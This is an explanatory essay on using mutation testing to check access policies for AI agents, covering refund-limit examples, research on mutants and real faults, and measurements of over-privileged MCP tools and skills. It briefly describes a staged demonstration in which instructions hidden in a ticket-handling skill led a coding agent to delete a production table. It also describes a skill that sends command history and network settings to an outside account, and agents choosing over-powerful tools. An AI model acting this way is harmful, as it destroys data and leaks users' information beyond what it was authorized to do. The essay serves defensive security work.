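Tests against the policy engine are cheaper than agent runs, so they should come first and cover every mutant. For a policy like the support agent's, the tester runs all the mutants at the engine, uses a solver to set aside the equivalent ones, and adds requests until none of the others survives. Recorded agent runs are a good source of requests, especially calls that the policy denied. *AgentAssay* proposes reusing such records to avoid paying for new runs. A replay is reliable only up to the first request that gets a different answer, because the agent might have acted differently after that.

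Next, the tester should test the enforcement point by calling each tool at least once with the engine set to deny everything. Other tests should check that the engine receives the right arguments, that an engine failure blocks the call, and that approvals and log entries happen when they should. The tester should also load one narrowing mutant into the running system, such as a policy without the rule that permits refunds, and submit an ordinary refund. If the refund still goes through, the system isn't using that policy, so good results at the engine don't show how the system will behave.

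Running a sample of mutants through the whole agent is worthwhile only after that. The most useful mutants widen access to tools that can do serious harm, such as moving money or sending data outside the company. The support agent's policy has six widening mutants, so running one well-chosen message for each up to 14 times would take at most 84 runs. These runs show whether the team's ordinary monitoring would notice the excess permission, and how the agent uses it. The original policy also needs whole-agent tests, to find unexpected routes to a forbidden result. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's coverage criterion can show which restrictions these tests exercised.

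Which tests to repeat depends on what has changed. A new rule needs new mutants and another run of the engine tests. A new tool needs its own enforcement tests even if nobody has edited the policy, as the bank's later services showed. A new model can change every result from the whole agent, but results from a deterministic engine remain valid. Microsoft recommends choosing a fixed set of test cases before comparing remedies, and provides a way to run ASSERT automatically whenever developers change the code. Engine tests are fast enough to run on every change, while the agent sample can wait for a new model, a new tool or a release.

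## Does a high mutation score show that the permissions are right?

Mutation testing assumes the original policy is correct. Suppose the company meant to let its support agent refund up to $30, but whoever wrote the policy typed 50. The six tests from the earlier example still pass, and they still kill all ten mutants. The mutation score is 1, yet the agent can refund $20 more than it should.

The expected answers in all six tests are correct. On an ordinary account, the expected answers are a permit for $30 and a denial for $51, which are right under both the policy's limit and the company's. The policy is wrong only for refunds from $31 to $50, and no test covers that range because the tester chose $51 based on the limit in the policy. A tester who had read the company's rule would have tried $31, and that test would have failed.

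Adding tests to raise the score can make this worse. One possible mutant lowers the limit to $30, which is what the company wanted, and survives the six tests. To kill it, the tester needs to add a test with a refund between $31 and $50, such as $50, and give the expected answer. If the tester copies that answer from the policy, the expected answer will be to permit the refund. The test will kill the mutant, but it will also fail when somebody corrects the limit. If the tester instead asks the finance department what should happen to a $50 refund, the tester will learn that the limit is wrong.

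### Expected answers from a separate source

The usual reply to this objection is to take the expected answers from a separate statement of what the policy should do. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) treats this as necessary, because a checker can only find an error by comparing the rules with a second representation of the security goals. That representation may be a formal specification, a set of test cases, or a pattern inferred from existing permissions.

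Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues built a framework called TXPAINT for comparing a policy with the access rights it is meant to grant, described in *Testing Access Control Policies against Intended Access Rights* (2016). They tried it on a real XACML policy for a student matching service at the University of Nottingham. The university had also published a table of intended rights, under which students taking Spanish, German, Italian or French could use the service, while students without a course, placement coordinators and everyone else could not. The policy had one rule permitting students on any of the four courses and another denying everyone else.

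TXPAINT generated 127 requests by combining values from the policy, including requests with several roles or courses at once. The team thought 127 answers were too many to check by hand, so they used mutants to shorten the list. They kept 31 requests, which killed 48 per cent of the mutants, as many as the full set did. They then checked the nine requests that the policy permitted against the table, and five contradicted it. One was from a student taking both French and German, although the table, read strictly, allows only one course. The other four were from people who were both students on a course and placement coordinators.

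Requests with a kill ratio of 48 per cent exposed five discrepancies in a two-rule policy, while six tests with a perfect score do not show whether the refund limit is right. The requests exposed the discrepancies because somebody compared the answers with a document other than the policy, which nobody did for the six tests.

A person had to make the comparison and, to save effort, checked only the permits, so any wrongful denials among the other 22 requests would have gone unnoticed. Shortening the list also removed 96 requests, and Bertolino and colleagues warn that a request that kills no additional mutants may still contain the combination that reveals a violation. They also point out that the table itself may be wrong. Whoever wrote it may have meant "at least one course", in which case the policy is right about the student taking two. A discrepancy shows only that the table and the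 policy disagree, and somebody with authority has to decide which is right.

The user of a personal agent may be the only person who knows the intended rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a controlled study of 113 people with no professional software background. Protection was weaker when participants wrote their own rules. Most of those rules told the agent to ask, and participants had approved most of the overreach that went through. The paper describes a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a reusable rule. A tester can't get an expected answer from a rule that only postpones the decision.

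Inferring the goals from existing permissions takes less work. Shen describes a system, Bazz, that compares people in the same group and flags those whose access differs. A company with twenty support agents could compare their refund limits the same way, which would flag one agent with a $50 limit if the other nineteen had $30 limits. But the comparison would not reveal a mistake if somebody had copied the same wrong policy to all twenty.

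### Do seeded errors stand in for real ones?

Even when the expected answers are reliable, using a mutation score to judge tests assumes that tests that catch seeded errors also catch real ones. Researchers have tested this assumption on ordinary programs, and the link between catching seeded errors and catching real ones has looked weaker as their controls have improved.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each for a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults found during testing and use. On average, a suite detected 75 per cent of the mutants and 77 per cent of the real faults. But individual suites varied much more on real faults (53 to 97 per cent) than on mutants (65 to 82 per cent), so one suite's mutation score could be a poor guide to the real faults it would catch.

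Seven other programs in the study had faults that engineers had planted by hand. In those programs, the suites' detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points higher for mutants than for planted faults. Andrews and colleagues argue that the planted faults were unusually hard to detect, partly because the engineers had discarded those that many tests caught. The study's evidence about real faults therefore comes from only one program.

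Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed by a single test, which caught the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also kill more mutants, and it did for 73 per cent of the faults.

When the extra test ran no new code, it killed no more mutants in 40 per cent of cases and only one to three more in another 45 per cent. There were about 640 mutants per fault on average, so three more kills would raise the kill ratio by less than half a percentage point. A team could therefore add a test that catches a serious fault and see almost no change in the ratio.

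Better mutation operators would have helped with 32 of the 95 faults that had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues found no suitable operator for the other 63, which made up 17 per cent of all the faults. In 37 of those 63, the algorithm was wrong, and in seven the program contained code that should have been deleted. In a permission policy, the nearest equivalent to a wrong algorithm is a set of rules built on a misunderstanding, and to the unwanted code, a permit rule that should not exist.

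They also found a moderate or strong correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults, which code coverage alone didn't explain. But they didn't control for the number of tests. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues controlled for this, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 among test suites of varying size, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of equal size. Larger suites kill more mutants and catch more faults, which accounts for most of the apparent correlation.

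Test suites with very high mutation scores were still better at catching many faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly more likely to catch 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the chance of detection rose by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C.

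Their explanation is that most mutants behave little like the faults and dilute the score. For half of the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, but only about 1 per cent of all mutants behaved even moderately like one. This supports using mutants to find missing tests, but gives much less support to ranking a team that scores 0.9 above one that scores 0.7, particularly if the first team has more tests.

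Kahani and Bagherzadeh rely on two of these studies, from 2005 and 2014, to justify mutation scores for agents, but provide no comparable data on permissions. They also say Andrews and colleagues confirmed the link on manually seeded faults, but those were the faults where the match failed.

### Mutants written by language models

If most mutants are irrelevant, one remedy is to make fewer, better ones. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave language models the code and existing tests for small Python problems and asked them to write mutants, each with one subtle error that those tests would miss. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether each error was real.

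Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a confirmed error for 144 of 164 problems (88 per cent), but for only 20 when it could not see the tests. With feedback and up to three attempts, the best result was 163. On a second collection of 378 problems, it produced a confirmed error for 79 per cent in a single attempt.

A conventional tool with fixed operators made the same tests look much better. It generated 1,778 mutants that ran, and the original tests, about eight per problem, killed 1,473 of them, a kill ratio of 83 per cent, even though nearly all the test suites had a gap.

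This experiment used a larger set of tests as its standard, not a record of real bugs. The authors examined 65 mutants that even the larger set had missed and classified 49 as genuine errors, nine as equivalent and seven as ambiguous because the problem was unclear. For real bugs, Kiele and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mutants written by language models had a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times that of rule-based ones.

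The same approach should suit permission policies. Given the support agent's policy and its six tests, a model might narrow the forbid rule like this:

```
forbid(refund)      when { account is flagged && amount > 20 };
```

The mutated policy still denies the test's $30 refund on a flagged account, so the mutant survives, even though the agent can now pay $20 to a flagged account. A catalogue of fixed operators probably wouldn't include this change, but a real author might make it to spare customers trouble over small sums.

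The mutation score is meaningless for mutants like these, because the model chooses them to survive the tests and a low score is inevitable. The useful result is the list of survivors, each of which may reveal a missing test.

### Studies of real access mistakes

The software studies compared mutants with faults that developers had fixed. A similar study of permission policies would need versions of each policy from before and after a mistake was corrected, and a test that exposes the mistake. Researchers could then check, as Just and colleagues did, whether that test also kills mutants that the older tests missed. Shen's survey covers real misconfigurations but does not compare them with mutants. It lists seven publicly reported leaks from 2016 to 2019, ranging from 42,000 hospital patients' information to 154 million voter records.

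Collecting a fair sample of policy errors would be difficult. People who lose access complain, and somebody fixes the rule. Shen observes that when a rule grants too much, the system behaves normally and nobody complains. Capital One discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the initial misconfiguration. Bug reports would therefore contain too many narrowing errors, while a list of leaks contains only widening errors that somebody exploited or noticed. The mistakes language models make when writing policies are easier to collect in large numbers, so they may be the best place to start.

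### Policies that are too broad from the start

Small single changes leave out the mistake of granting far too much in the first place, and a mutation score can even favor it. Consider the broadest possible Cedar policy:

```
permit(principal, action, resource);
```

A policy whose only rule permits every request can get a perfect mutation score from one test, with no denial tests. No change can widen this policy, so every mutant that isn't equivalent must narrow it. If the only mutation operators are deleting the rule and turning it into a forbid rule, both mutants block every request, and a single test that reads a ticket kills them both.

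Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many agents have more permissions than they need, although each covers something slightly different. Many of these measurements concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call tools on separate servers. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, including ones that delete files and workflow logs, and most programs that connect agents to such servers give users no easy way to select a safe subset. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, adds that permissions accumulate because new features request more access and nobody withdraws it when a feature is removed.

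*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP plugins and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. Those figures show how many plugins have powerful access, but many of them may need it. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) found that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4 per cent) could handle files although they weren't listed in the file-system category. This is also only a rough indicator of excessive access, because a server that stores an agent's notes has good reason to write files.

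The same paper describes a gap that no policy test would reveal. The approval prompt checks the arguments the agent declares, but a server on the user's own machine runs as a separate process with the machine's ordinary file permissions. A policy could correctly limit the agent to one folder while the server reads others.

The most direct measurement comes from *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied skills, the packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The paper counts an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it or the task still succeeds without it. Its tool generates tasks for each skill, removes the suspicious action and runs the skill again. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (about 10 per cent) took at least one excessive action.

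One example from Wu and colleagues is a skill called "deep-work", which records work sessions and charts them. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history to send out. The researchers stress that the same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another, so a fixed rule that either allows or blocks sending reports would be wrong for some users. Because they count actions, their figure isn't the share of agents with excess permissions, and a strict policy might have blocked some of those actions.

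Agents also use the excess access they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the eleven language-model agents chose a more powerful one in over 30 per cent of cases. An agent may therefore use an unnecessary permission even when no attacker is involved.

Deleting an agent's permissions one at a time, as Aletheia does, can help find the ones that somebody should remove.

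### Rules that nobody wrote

A policy can also be wrong because a rule is missing. Suppose the author had forgotten about flagged accounts. The support agent's policy would have three rules and eight mutants, and the five tests that don't involve a flagged account would kill all eight. The score would be 1, the same as with the fourth rule and the sixth test. Operators that change or delete rules can't act on a rule that isn't there. An operator that adds rules could produce the missing one by chance, but someone would still have to recognize that this mutant was better than the original.

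Access can also grow without any edit to the policy. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. If an update adds a tool that deletes repositories, the agent can use it without anyone's approval. The policy file and its tests stay the same, so the mutation score doesn't change.

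Whether this does harm depends on how the policy treats unfamiliar tools. The support agent's policy lists its three tools and denies the rest, so it would block the new one. A policy that permits everything on a server would allow it. If the engine accepts tool names that aren't in its schema, a tester can check this in advance by requesting an invented tool and confirming that the policy denies the request.

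### Harm from permitted steps

Every test of the support agent's policy so far consists of one request. Suppose the agent reads one customer's ticket, which contains a home address and a complaint about a neighbor, and then emails the contents to the neighbor, who is also a customer. The policy rightly permits each call, because the agent needs to read tickets and email customers. The policy lacks a restriction on where information from one call may go in the next, and no mutant of a single rule represents that restriction.

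*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration staged by Eve Security, a security vendor. A developer asked a coding agent to make a fix described in a ticket. The agent loaded a small skill for handling tickets, and an instruction in that skill led it to delete a production table of insurance claims. Migdal observes that reading the ticket, loading the skill and opening a database connection can each look ordinary.

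The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens, and the vendor has an interest in the problem. The sequence of calls is also only part of the problem. The agent didn't need the right to delete a production table to close a ticket, and one denial test for that call would have exposed the excess permission if someone had thought to write it. The leaked address is harder to prevent because the agent should be able to make each of the calls involved, so only a rule that depends on earlier events could block the leak.

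### When the score becomes a target

A team can reach a required score without making its agent any safer. The quickest way is to have a solver find a request that kills each surviving mutant, then copy the expected answers from the current policy. This produces a perfect score in minutes, but it also copies the policy's mistakes into the tests.

Easy mutants also raise the score. Suppose the support agent gains 16 more tools, each with a simple permit rule and a test that uses it. Deleting each new rule gives 16 mutants, and turning each into a forbid rule gives another 16. The new tests kill all 32. Together with the three original job tests, they kill 36 of 42 mutants, for a score of 0.86. The team still has no denial tests, and all six original widening mutants survive.

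Cutting tests is risky for the same reason. A team that wants a faster suite may drop every test that doesn't raise the score. The $50 and $30 refund tests kill the same two of the ten mutants, so the team might drop either one, but only the $50 test would catch a limit lowered to $40. Just and colleagues warn that test suites trimmed this way may catch fewer real faults even though their mutation scores stay the same.

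### Separate scores for widening and narrowing

One remedy is to report separate scores for mutants that widen permissions and mutants that narrow them. The table does this for several of the examples and for part of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiment. The last row counts a mutant as widening if it relaxes a restriction, and as narrowing if it tightens one or withdraws a tool. It excludes all other mutants and uses the changed-outcome criterion.

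| Tests | Narrowing mutants killed | Widening mutants killed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, three job tests | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.40 |
| The same, with an email to an outsider and a $1,000 refund on a flagged account | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.70 |
| Support agent with 16 more tools, job tests only | 36 of 36 | 0 of 6 | 0.86 |
| Developer-style tests (Kahani and Bagherzadeh) | 123 of 125 | 77 of 125 | 0.80 |

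The developer-style tests missed 48 of the 125 relaxed restrictions. The combined score of 0.80 obscures these misses because the tests caught nearly every mutant that removed a tool. The third row has the highest combined score in the table but the worst protection against excess access.

The case for separate scores is strong because, with an average, a team can make up for missing denial tests by writing more tests of the kind it would have written anyway.

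A mutant that moves a permission from one tool to another belongs in both columns, but it should count as killed in the widening column only if a denial test kills it. With six widening mutants, one survivor changes the score by 17 percentage points, so the counts should accompany any percentage. The policy that permits everything has no widening score, and a report should state that instead of leaving the column blank.

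A widening score also gives every mutant the same weight. A refund limit that is one dollar too high counts as much as a deleted ban on refunds to flagged accounts, so a list of the surviving widening mutants is more useful to a reviewer than either score. The team can record next to each mutant the extra access it would give, whether the company would accept that access, and who decided.
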